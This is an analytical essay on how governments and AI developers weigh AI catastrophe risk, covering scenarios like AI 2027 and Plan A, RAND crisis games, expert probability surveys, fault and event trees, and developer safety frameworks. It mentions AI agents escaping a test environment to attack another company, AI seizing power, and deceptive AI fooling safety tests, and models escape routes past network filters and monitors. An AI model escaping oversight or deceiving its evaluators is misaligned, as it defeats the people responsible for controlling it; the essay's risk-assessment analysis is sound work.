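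Many American politicians want to beat China to AGI, for example. The writer Gwern asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up. It could attack Chinese computers, offer China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth, and each choice leads to a very different future. Retraining programmes, to take another example, have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, but a writer who describes AI taking over all office work has to say which jobs the retrained workers would take and how soon AI could do those too.

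The method also changed the project's own plans. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either built a superhuman coder. The team then realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added an emergency programme to the draft to develop it.

Their treatment of legal liability is less convincing. They imagine that in 2027 OpenBrain has a powerful system it may not be able to control, and DeepCent is two months behind. Liability law has little influence on OpenBrain's decision, so they conclude that liability law doesn't address the important part of the problem. But this result depends on the future they chose. Liability could matter a great deal in a future with more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where a company's agents harm an outsider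 and everyone involved survives and can go to court. The authors accept that people concerned about other threats may reasonably choose other scenarios.

They also accept that passing the test doesn't make a policy good. They compare the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint, which lets the client reject impossible buildings without accepting every possible one. Writing a scenario can give its author false confidence, and it can draw readers into arguments about unimportant details. Above all, people may become attached to one future and neglect the others in which the policy would have to work.

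The test is also weak because an advocate writes both the policy and the world around it. If a plan depends on China signing a treaty, the advocate can write that China signs. The test would be much harder if an opponent chose the complications. An opponent of the Ban Superintelligence Act could ask its supporters to explain how the new department would recognise a dangerous model before anyone had trained it, and why unlicensed developers abroad would not overtake the licensed firms. Supporters could in turn ask Narayanan and Kapoor to describe a week in which an unreleased model escapes, and to explain how society's defences hold.

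### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its own advice and published *AI 2040*, a scenario about how the world could avoid disaster. It describes "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Scott Alexander calls Plan A a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

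ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, sets out the steps:

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the development of new models, while people keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI stays at or below the level of top human experts; by 2035 it does about 85 percent of work |
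| 2035–2039 | The limit remains while researchers learn to train honest AI and verify that it is safe |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit, and AI systems help to check their successors |

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the principles behind the deal. Frontier training centres would publish their methods so that outsiders could study them and notice cheating. Several companies in several countries would have similar capabilities, which is meant to keep any of them from dominating. Each side could also destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal, for example with a kill switch, so neither would gain much by breaking the agreement. Such detail is the main advantage of the format, because people have called for international agreements on AI for years, and this one at least includes a reason why a country would not cheat.

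A reader can also check whether the numbers fit together. ITmedia reports that in the story, each American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year in 2035. For about 340 million people, this comes to $340 trillion a year, more than 11 times the present output of the American economy. If the economy were still near its present size in 2030, it would have to grow by an average of about 62 percent a year for five years, even if the government paid out everything the economy produced. Growth in the story does reach about 100 percent a year, so the dividend does not contradict the rest of it, but a reader who doubts that growth has no reason to believe in the dividend.

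The timing is more worrying. The authors wanted a pause before either country reached superhuman coding, and the pause in Plan A comes in 2029. Yet Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder, a similar milestone, was mid-2028. If the two milestones are close in time, then by his estimate the pause would more likely than not come too late. The plan would need an earlier pause or a version that still works after the milestone.

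It also depends heavily on politics. A reader commenting on the announcement said that the story seems to assume American leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by about 2028. The reader thought a government with this view would probably take over the AI companies, and that the plan leaves out this possibility. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the proposal as slowing superintelligence down until the world is ready, but the commenter objects that the world would already have to be fairly ready to agree to the slowdown.

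### Twenty-six games at RAND

In a crisis exercise, the organisers write the beginning and the players decide what to do next. RAND ran 26 such games about AI and the economy between April 2025 and May 2026, and describes them in *Infinite Potential*. It uses a format called "The Day After", in which players face a plausible crisis and discuss what it means and how to respond. A game typically had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from America, Europe and Asia, and included people who had served in government, led companies or civil-society groups, specialised in AI policy, or worked at think tanks.

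In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs much faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could respond. They also noticed that if machines do the work, governments collect less income tax just as more people need help. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and gain power comparable to that of governments. Competition with China had no easy answer, since faster adoption could worsen unrest at home and slower adoption could mean falling behind.

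This agreement among players is not evidence that these things will happen. RAND gave them a crisis in which AI had already outpaced the government, so their conclusion that AI could overwhelm the government partly repeats that premise. If the crisis had been that companies had spent heavily on AI that didn't work, the 26 groups would probably have agreed on the need to protect banks and pension funds. The players also came from similar professions and had probably read many of the same reports, so it would be a mistake to count the games as 26 independent observations. RAND staff used an AI tool to combine the notes from the games and then reviewed the result, so the summary may omit some minority opinions.

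The games are better evidence about present institutions. Montgomery and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict. Hospital capacity could be checked without believing that an attack was likely. Officials could use RAND's results in the same way, by checking now whether the government has timely data on job losses and whether it could pay emergency support without a new law. RAND recommends building both capabilities, along with a government capacity to evaluate frontier models without relying on the companies' own reports.

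A two-hour discussion can't show whether the players' responses would work. In a longer game with opposing teams, somebody playing China or an AI company would try to get around each new rule. The AI Futures Project values its own exercises because each participant follows the interests of an assigned role. A commenter on the scenario scrutiny proposal replied that real leaders often act from pride or impulse, which rational players would miss. RAND also reports on 17 games, held between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or were about European crises. Comparing games with different players could show which conclusions depend on who plays, but only if RAND also varied the opening crisis.

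### When fiction guides policy

Montgomery and Nelson worry about how storylines affect people in power. They distinguish probabilistic thinking, in which officials estimate how likely outcomes are, from possibilistic thinking, in which they imagine outcomes and concentrate on the consequences. Possibilistic thinking can reveal unlikely dangers that officials had treated as impossible, but it can also frighten them so much that they stop considering likelihood.

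The examples come mainly from national security. By one count, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for it led the military to keep missiles ready for immediate launch and to organize its decision-making around speed, which made an accidental war more likely. Before the invasion of Iraq, some American officials followed the "one percent doctrine" and treated a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty, which multiplies the threat's weight in an expected-value calculation by 100. President Clinton increased spending on defences against biological weapons after reading a novel with a biologically implausible premise.

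Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and consulting experts on each. They also want writers to make only a "minimal rewrite of the future", without heroic assumptions about technology or organisations. This is good advice for an exercise about next year, but over a longer period it could exclude the developments that matter most. A writer who followed it in 2020 would have had trouble justifying a story in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a test in 2026 and attacked another company. The rule against heroic assumptions is easier to apply to institutions, where it counts against optimistic assumptions, such as two rival governments cooperating for a decade, as well as pessimistic ones.

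They also criticise the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, because it distracts from more likely dangers. They include an AI that deliberately seizes power among those dangers, so even these critics of fictional futures consider a takeover plausible enough to discuss.

### Forecasts that change what happens

People who read a forecast can act on it and so change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry adopted it as a timetable because companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind.

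Forecasts of AGI could work the same way. Predictions that it will arrive soon attract money and talent, which help it arrive sooner, while sceptical forecasts can reduce investment or make governments complacent. AI 2027 could unintentionally have such an effect. In its version of 2026, China's leaders commit to a race and plan to steal an American model. An American official who believes this has a reason to race harder, and a Chinese official who sees the Americans racing has a reason to do what the story describes. The story has reached people who could act on it, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in a 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that he had read it.

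A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If the United States and China adopted Plan A because they feared superintelligence in 2030, no superintelligence would arrive that year, and the forecast would look wrong. But a forecaster who was wrong about 2030 anyway could also claim that the warning had worked. To tell the two cases apart, forecasters would have to state in advance what they expect if governments act and what they expect if they don't. AI 2027's two endings do this only in part, because they split at one company's decision late in the story, after most of the predictions that anyone could have scored.

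## Can probability estimates replace both methods?

An official who knew the chance of losing control of AI would hardly need scenarios or worst cases. In the earlier table with three futures, waiting is the best choice until that chance reaches about 1.2 percent, building resilience is best from there to about 10 percent, and restricting AI is best above that. With probabilities, an official can also weigh ordinary harms against disasters. Scenario writers can't make that comparison if they give no likelihoods, and people who use maximin refuse to make it.

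### Where would the number come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments have no usable estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. They accept that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events, but argue that no known method can justify this one to a sceptic.

Forecasters have no similar past cases to count. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

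Forecasters also lack the kind of precise model that astronomers have for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent, because the outcome depends on research and politics. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but these estimates give no information about whether people would lose control.

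That leaves personal judgement, and judgements differ enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, held a tournament on existential risks. It included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. They gave these chances of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
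|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

Track records can't show which group to believe. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives 1 percent to an event that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0001 points, even if the true chance was one in a million. Giving 60 percent instead of 70 to an event that does happen adds 0.07 points to the penalty, as much as 700 of those overestimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never forecasting below 1 percent. They calculate that it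 would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by Brier score.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. Under another common scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to round up. They concede that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but find them less persuasive. They also think that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers. This last point concerns the legitimacy of government and would hold even if the risk were high.

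"AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even a reliable probability would not be enough to guide policy. Officials would also have to know how a policy such as licensing changes the outcome, and experts disagree even about whether it would help or harm.

### The number behind a refusal

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has a stake in the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", but people understand such words very differently. They also say that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

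The earlier table partly supports her view. An official who accepts its payoffs and decides to wait is acting as if the chance of losing control were below 1.2 percent. But a decision shows only a range for that estimate. An official who builds resilience might put the chance at 2 percent or 9 percent, or might reject licensing as unjust regardless of the risk.

Stating numbers also exposes contradictions. One of Hickman's own examples is a sceptic who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. A sceptic who had used only the words "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying"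 would not have noticed the contradiction.

Hickman's main evidence that forecasts help with unusual events is the war in Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen. Russia invaded on 24 February. This was a success, but the forecasters had advantages that people forecasting extinction lack: Russia had already attacked Ukraine in 2014, news arrived daily, and they learned the answer within three months.

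Probability estimates can mislead officials too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

The strongest reply to their essay is a comment by the risk analyst Aryeh Englander, who accepts that the forecasts are unreliable. But he argues that if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and a policy should hold up whether the risk is high or negligible. Another reader pointed out that a single probability of doom combines the danger with people's response to it. If astronomers were sure that they could deflect every asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be absurd. Officials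 therefore need at least two estimates, one with the policy and one without it.

### What 272 experts said

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming no additional safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones, meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and organisations.

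For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated, on average, at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without additional safeguards. The table shows five of the risks.

| Risk | No additional safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
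| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with safeguards, no risk fell below 5 percent. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reported the result as "a very real risk" of an "international catastrophe" within five years. MIT Sloan, whose researchers helped run the study, announced that the risks are "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

The study's definition of "catastrophe" covers much more than mass death. A harm qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. American regulators typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, so a million deaths would be valued at more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold. Under this definition, an AI-assisted epidemic that killed 900,000 people would be classed as "severe", while a loss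 of just over $100 billion in which nobody died would be catastrophic. That sum is about a seventh of what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

Ordinary harms can add up to the financial threshold. One expert wrote that even with safeguards it would be extremely hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to $100 billion without any single event that people would call a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after test participants objected that some risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

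Other surveys also show the effect of the definition. Forecasting tournaments whose definition required about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. The tournaments also asked different people, so the definition probably explains a large part of the gap, but not all of it.

The 18 risks also overlap. Competition between developers would do harm mainly by leading them to release unsafe systems, and the resulting deaths might come from a weapon that the researchers counted under another heading. They didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs. That chance depends on how the risks are related, as it does for the 95 published scenarios.

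The averages hide a lot of disagreement. If nine experts say 2 percent and one says 90 percent, their average is 10.8 percent, although nobody believes anything close to that. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe is. The study's 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts differ or how wrong they might all be. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk, and specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject.

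Comparing the two columns is more useful than reading either one alone. Experts expected safeguards to cut the risk from competition by more than half, but the risk from concentrated power by only about two fifths. But the study's definition of "pragmatic" was deliberately vague, and experts may have imagined different safeguards, so a legislator can't use the second column to estimate what a licensing law would achieve.

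### How forecasters have done so far

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. Together, the two expert medians suggest roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so experts do not appear to consider AGI more likely than not by that date.

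The question is also about what panellists will agree on, which can differ from what is true. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier case, in which experts predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI in 2030, and the institute reported those shares as the scenarios' probabilities. An expert who expects 23 percent of the panel to choose a scenario may think it almost certain or almost impossible. The institute has since corrected its wording.

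Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress on short-term questions with clear answers. The 2022 tournament's 80 experts and 89 superforecasters also predicted AI's progress in mathematics. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts in the field 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* adds that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

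Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' figures, because trained forecasters have usually been more accurate than specialists. The Olympiad result is a reason to be less sure that this holds for AI. It doesn't show that 3 percent is a better estimate of extinction than 0.38 percent, since someone can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right about the risk of extinction. But faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and a forecaster who expected slow progress should reconsider any estimate that relied on that expectation.

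### Breaking the risk into steps

Engineers who assess nuclear plants usually divide a possible meltdown into smaller events, some of which they can measure, rather than asking experts for a single estimate of its probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want AI developers to do the same. They define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and then estimating the likelihood and severity of each. By their definition, probabilities cannot replace scenarios, because the probabilities are estimates of how likely those scenarios are.

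A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works backwards, much as worst-case reasoning does. Suppose the outcome is that an AI agent leaves a test environment unnoticed. It could get out through a faulty network filter (a 5 percent chance) or with a stolen password (3 percent), and the monitoring system would also have to miss it (20 percent). If these are independent, the chance that at least one exit is open is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97), or about 7.9 percent. Multiplying that by 20 percent gives the chance of an unnoticed escape, about 1.6 percent.

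An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, like a scenario, and branches at each point where things could go well or badly. This one, with invented ranges, follows a path to losing control of AI:

1. Somebody builds AI that is capable of taking control.
2. That AI has aims that conflict with people's.
3. Nobody notices until it is able to act.
4. People fail to stop it.

Each step's probability assumes that the earlier ones have happened. If an analyst can say only that each of the four probabilities lies between 9 and 90 percent, their product could be as low as 0.09⁴, or about 0.007 percent, or as high as 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. To see how the results are distributed between these extremes, the analyst can use Monte Carlo estimation. A computer picks a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the four, and repeats this many thousands of times. Here every doubling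 within the range is equally likely, so a value between 10 and 20 percent comes up as often as one between 20 and 40.

| How the four uncertainties are related | Middle 90% of results | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.07% to 5.9% | 0.66% | 1.5% |
| All high or all low together | 0.01% to 41% | 0.66% | 7.1% |

Even in the independent case, the upper end is about 80 times the lower end. By the thresholds in the three-future table, about two thirds of the results favour waiting, 30 percent favour resilience and 2 percent favour restriction.

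The second row matters because the same fact could raise or lower the probabilities of several steps together. If AI turns out to be very good at deception, people are less likely to notice its aims and less likely to stop it. Allowing for this raises the average almost fivefold without changing any of the four ranges. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates of AI risk for neglecting such dependencies.

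The choice between the median and the average can also change the decision. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* multiplies uncertain steps in a similar way and gets a best estimate of 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Its author, Bates, warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs vary so widely, and prefers to emphasise that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That describes the spread fairly, but an official who maximises expected value needs the average. In the independent case, the average of 1.5 percent favours resilience, while the median of 0.66 percent would favour waiting.

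A tree can also show which research might change a decision. Suppose tests established that dangerous aims would go unnoticed at most 20 percent of the time. The third range would then run from 9 to 20 percent, the average in the independent case would fall to about 0.6 percent, and waiting would become the best choice. This only works if a deceptive AI couldn't fool the tests, and people worry about the third step because an AI might do that.

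### Inventing catastrophes and pricing them

A tree includes only the paths that somebody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central problem of AI risk analysis, because people tend to imagine future disasters that resemble past ones. They propose that permanent teams write detailed stories about possible catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, who decide what to charge for covering a risk, would then estimate the probability and cost of each catastrophe. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the cycle would start again with new or revised stories.

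The model for this is an American programme for terrorism insurance. For 2024, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the area of contamination, so an insurer could look up which buildings and workers it covered there.

In the simplest model, disasters of a given kind occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss drawn from some distribution. The expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. An AI-caused power failure that happens once in 20 years and costs $30 billion has an expected cost of $1.5 billion a year. A disaster that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $5 trillion has an expected cost of $5 billion a year. If the underwriters are wrong about the rate of the second disaster by a factor of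 ten, its true expected cost could be $0.5 billion or $50 billion a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. This is sensible because a detailed story can easily raise its readers' estimates, though underwriters would still be exposed to this effect when they read the stories. They also want the stories to explain causes and possible countermeasures, so that an underwriter can see where the chain of events might be interrupted.

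The proposal's weak point is the underwriter's probability estimate. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely the bomb is. They can do this well because they know what they have insured. But they have no more past cases than anyone else from which to estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented AI disaster, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them too. The proposal would still be useful for finding neglected dangers and estimating what they would cost.

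### When is a number good enough?

Officials often don't need a precise probability. A risk analyst commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends setting decision thresholds before estimating anything, because a probability of doom matters only for particular decisions. The forecaster then has an easier question, such as whether the chance is above 10 percent. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of the threshold, the estimates are usable because they all lead to the same decision.

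By this test, the 2022 tournament's figures aren't enough to decide whether to license frontier models. If we treat its extinction estimates as chances of losing control in the three-future table, the best option is waiting at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, resilience at the AI experts' median of 3 percent, and restriction at the experts' upper quartile of 12 percent. Averaging the groups' estimates would produce a single answer, but it would hide the disagreement that the decision depends on.

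The same figures are good enough to justify a small precaution. Suppose that better security during tests causes a loss of 0.01 on the table's scale and removes a tenth of the chance of a loss of 100. It is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1 percent. Both medians are well above this, and so is the AI experts' lower quartile. Only the more sceptical superforecasters would object, and the loss they objected to would be very small. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates, so they could support this measure without accepting any of the numbers.

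Somebody still has to decide which estimates are credible. If officials count every published figure, from almost zero to near certainty, hardly any costly policy will pass. They could instead count only the forecasters they already trust, but then they can get whatever answer they like. They should therefore state which range they will use, and why, before they work out which policy it favours.

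## How do governments and developers choose the worst case they plan for?

The British government's written rule is to plan for the reasonable worst case, the most severe version of a risk that planners still consider plausible enough to prepare for. Officials consider how bad an event could get and then discard the highly unlikely extremes. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes each danger this way. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

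The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within five years. For terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts, they look only two years ahead, because those threats change faster. A chance below 0.2 percent scores 1, 0.2 to 1 percent scores 2, 1 to 5 percent scores 3, 5 to 25 percent scores 4, and anything higher scores 5. Impact scores range from 1 for minor to 5 for catastrophic. A pandemic of an unknown disease, in which up to half the population falls ill, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

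Officials have to choose how severe a scenario is before they can judge how likely it is. For loss of control of AI, they could choose agents that escape from a test and break into a company. That happened in 2026, so it would score high for likelihood and low for impact. They could also choose an AI system that no government can shut down, which would be catastrophic but might score only 1 for likelihood. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in Australia's The Strategist, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of losing control of an AI system within five years. That would score 4 on the British scale, the same as the pandemic, but officials would find the figure hard to use without knowing how severe a loss of control it refers to.

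Officials exclude some dangers before scoring them. An older guide to the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required evidence that a risk had at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring in the coming year. Over five years that is about 0.005 percent, so with this threshold, today's lowest band would cover risks whose probabilities differ by up to a factor of 40. Officials could also exclude a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it. These rules keep the register short, but they tend to exclude unprecedented dangers, whatever their true probability.

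### AI as a chronic risk

The register focuses on acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. Departments must also show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, for example how AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) added that the technology department keeps a separate register of AI risks, which does include loss-of-control scenarios.

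This arrangement works well when the response to an emergency doesn't depend on its cause. Hospitals need generators in a national power cut whether an AI system, a human hacker or a storm caused it, and British planners deliberately prepare for consequences that different emergencies share. But stopping an AI system that is copying itself between rented servers would require legal powers over data centres, and those powers wouldn't help in a flood. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that officials can work out who would detect such an escape, and which powers they would need, without estimating how likely it is. The Hugging Face attack, which became public two days after the register came out, was also an event rather than a gradual process.

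Planners can also prepare for the wrong kind of worst case. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) says that editions before 2023 assumed a pandemic would be an illness like influenza, because plans for it would largely suit other respiratory diseases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, those plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. The government has since begun to use several different scenarios for a risk when one is not enough.

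### The largest pipe in the reactor

Nuclear regulators legally require a plant to be able to withstand a chosen worst case, called a design-basis accident, without endangering the public. For most American reactors, the best-known example is a complete break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. Designers must plan for this break even if nobody has shown that it is likely. They have to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal around the fuel below about 1,200°C, even if another important component failed at the same time.

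The requirement gives engineers a definite target, but it can distract them from smaller faults. A 1975 US government study found that small leaks and ordinary equipment failures contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large break. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

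The Fukushima nuclear plant was designed for too small a tsunami. The original design assumed a height of about 3 metres, which the plant's owner later raised to about 6. In 2008 the company calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it had still not built defences against one that large when waves of roughly 14 metres hit in 2011.

Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. AI developers can't yet give comparable guarantees. They train models instead of designing each part, so nobody can calculate whether a model will refuse every dangerous request the way an engineer can calculate whether a pump will cool a reactor after a pipe breaks.

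### An extreme case called business as usual

RCP8.5 is a climate scenario in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 and warm the planet by about 5°C. Its creators placed it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy. Many researchers and journalists later presented it as "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of taking no further action.

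In *Nature* in 2020, the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They thought existing policies would lead to roughly 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1 percent of it and considered it useful for planning through mid-century.

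Whether RCP8.5 is a good choice depends on the decision. An engineer who builds a sea wall to last a century has good reason to test it against an extreme case. An economist who uses the same case to estimate the cost of present policies will probably get a figure that is too high. Officials who expect very capable AI could make a similar mistake by treating the British government's Take-Off scenario as a forecast.

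### Risk scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union asks developers to write their own scenarios. Developers who sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires its signatories to consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

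For each risk, the developer describes how its model could lead to harm. It then gathers evidence, including tests of the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express the estimate as a number, as a position on a risk matrix or in words.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance. These include capability tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and a safety margin for errors in the tests and safeguards. Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable if it succeeds at some dangerous task half the time, but the tests might underestimate the success rate by 15 percentage points. The developer should then act when the measured rate reaches 35 percent. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead, which could mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing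 the model.

The Code makes developers explain how harm could happen, which test scores alone do not show. Touzet and colleagues emphasise that a capability is only one input to an estimate of risk. But the developer writes the scenarios, sets the criteria and judges the result, so it could make a model look acceptable by imagining only mild harms. The European Commission can challenge the developer's reasoning. Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which independent experts audit the developer's work and regulators compare the results with limits society set beforehand.

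### When a developer cannot rule out danger

British officials could leave a risk off the register for lack of evidence. The leading AI developers, by contrast, have often treated a model as dangerous because they lacked evidence that it wasn't.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated High could add to existing ways of causing severe harm, and one rated Critical could create new ways. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

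| Date | Model | Rating | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence, but a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule out High capability |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Possibly Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule out Critical capability |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | First model to cross the threshold |

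In August, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities. The rule therefore affects how OpenAI classifies and protects a model, but does not by itself stop a release. A company that classifies a model cautiously can still release it too early if it overestimates its safeguards.

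Anthropic reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. In 2026 it relied more on judgement in its system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed the next thresholds for AI research and for weapons, but it concluded that this model had not. For AI research, it relied partly on a survey of 16 employees.

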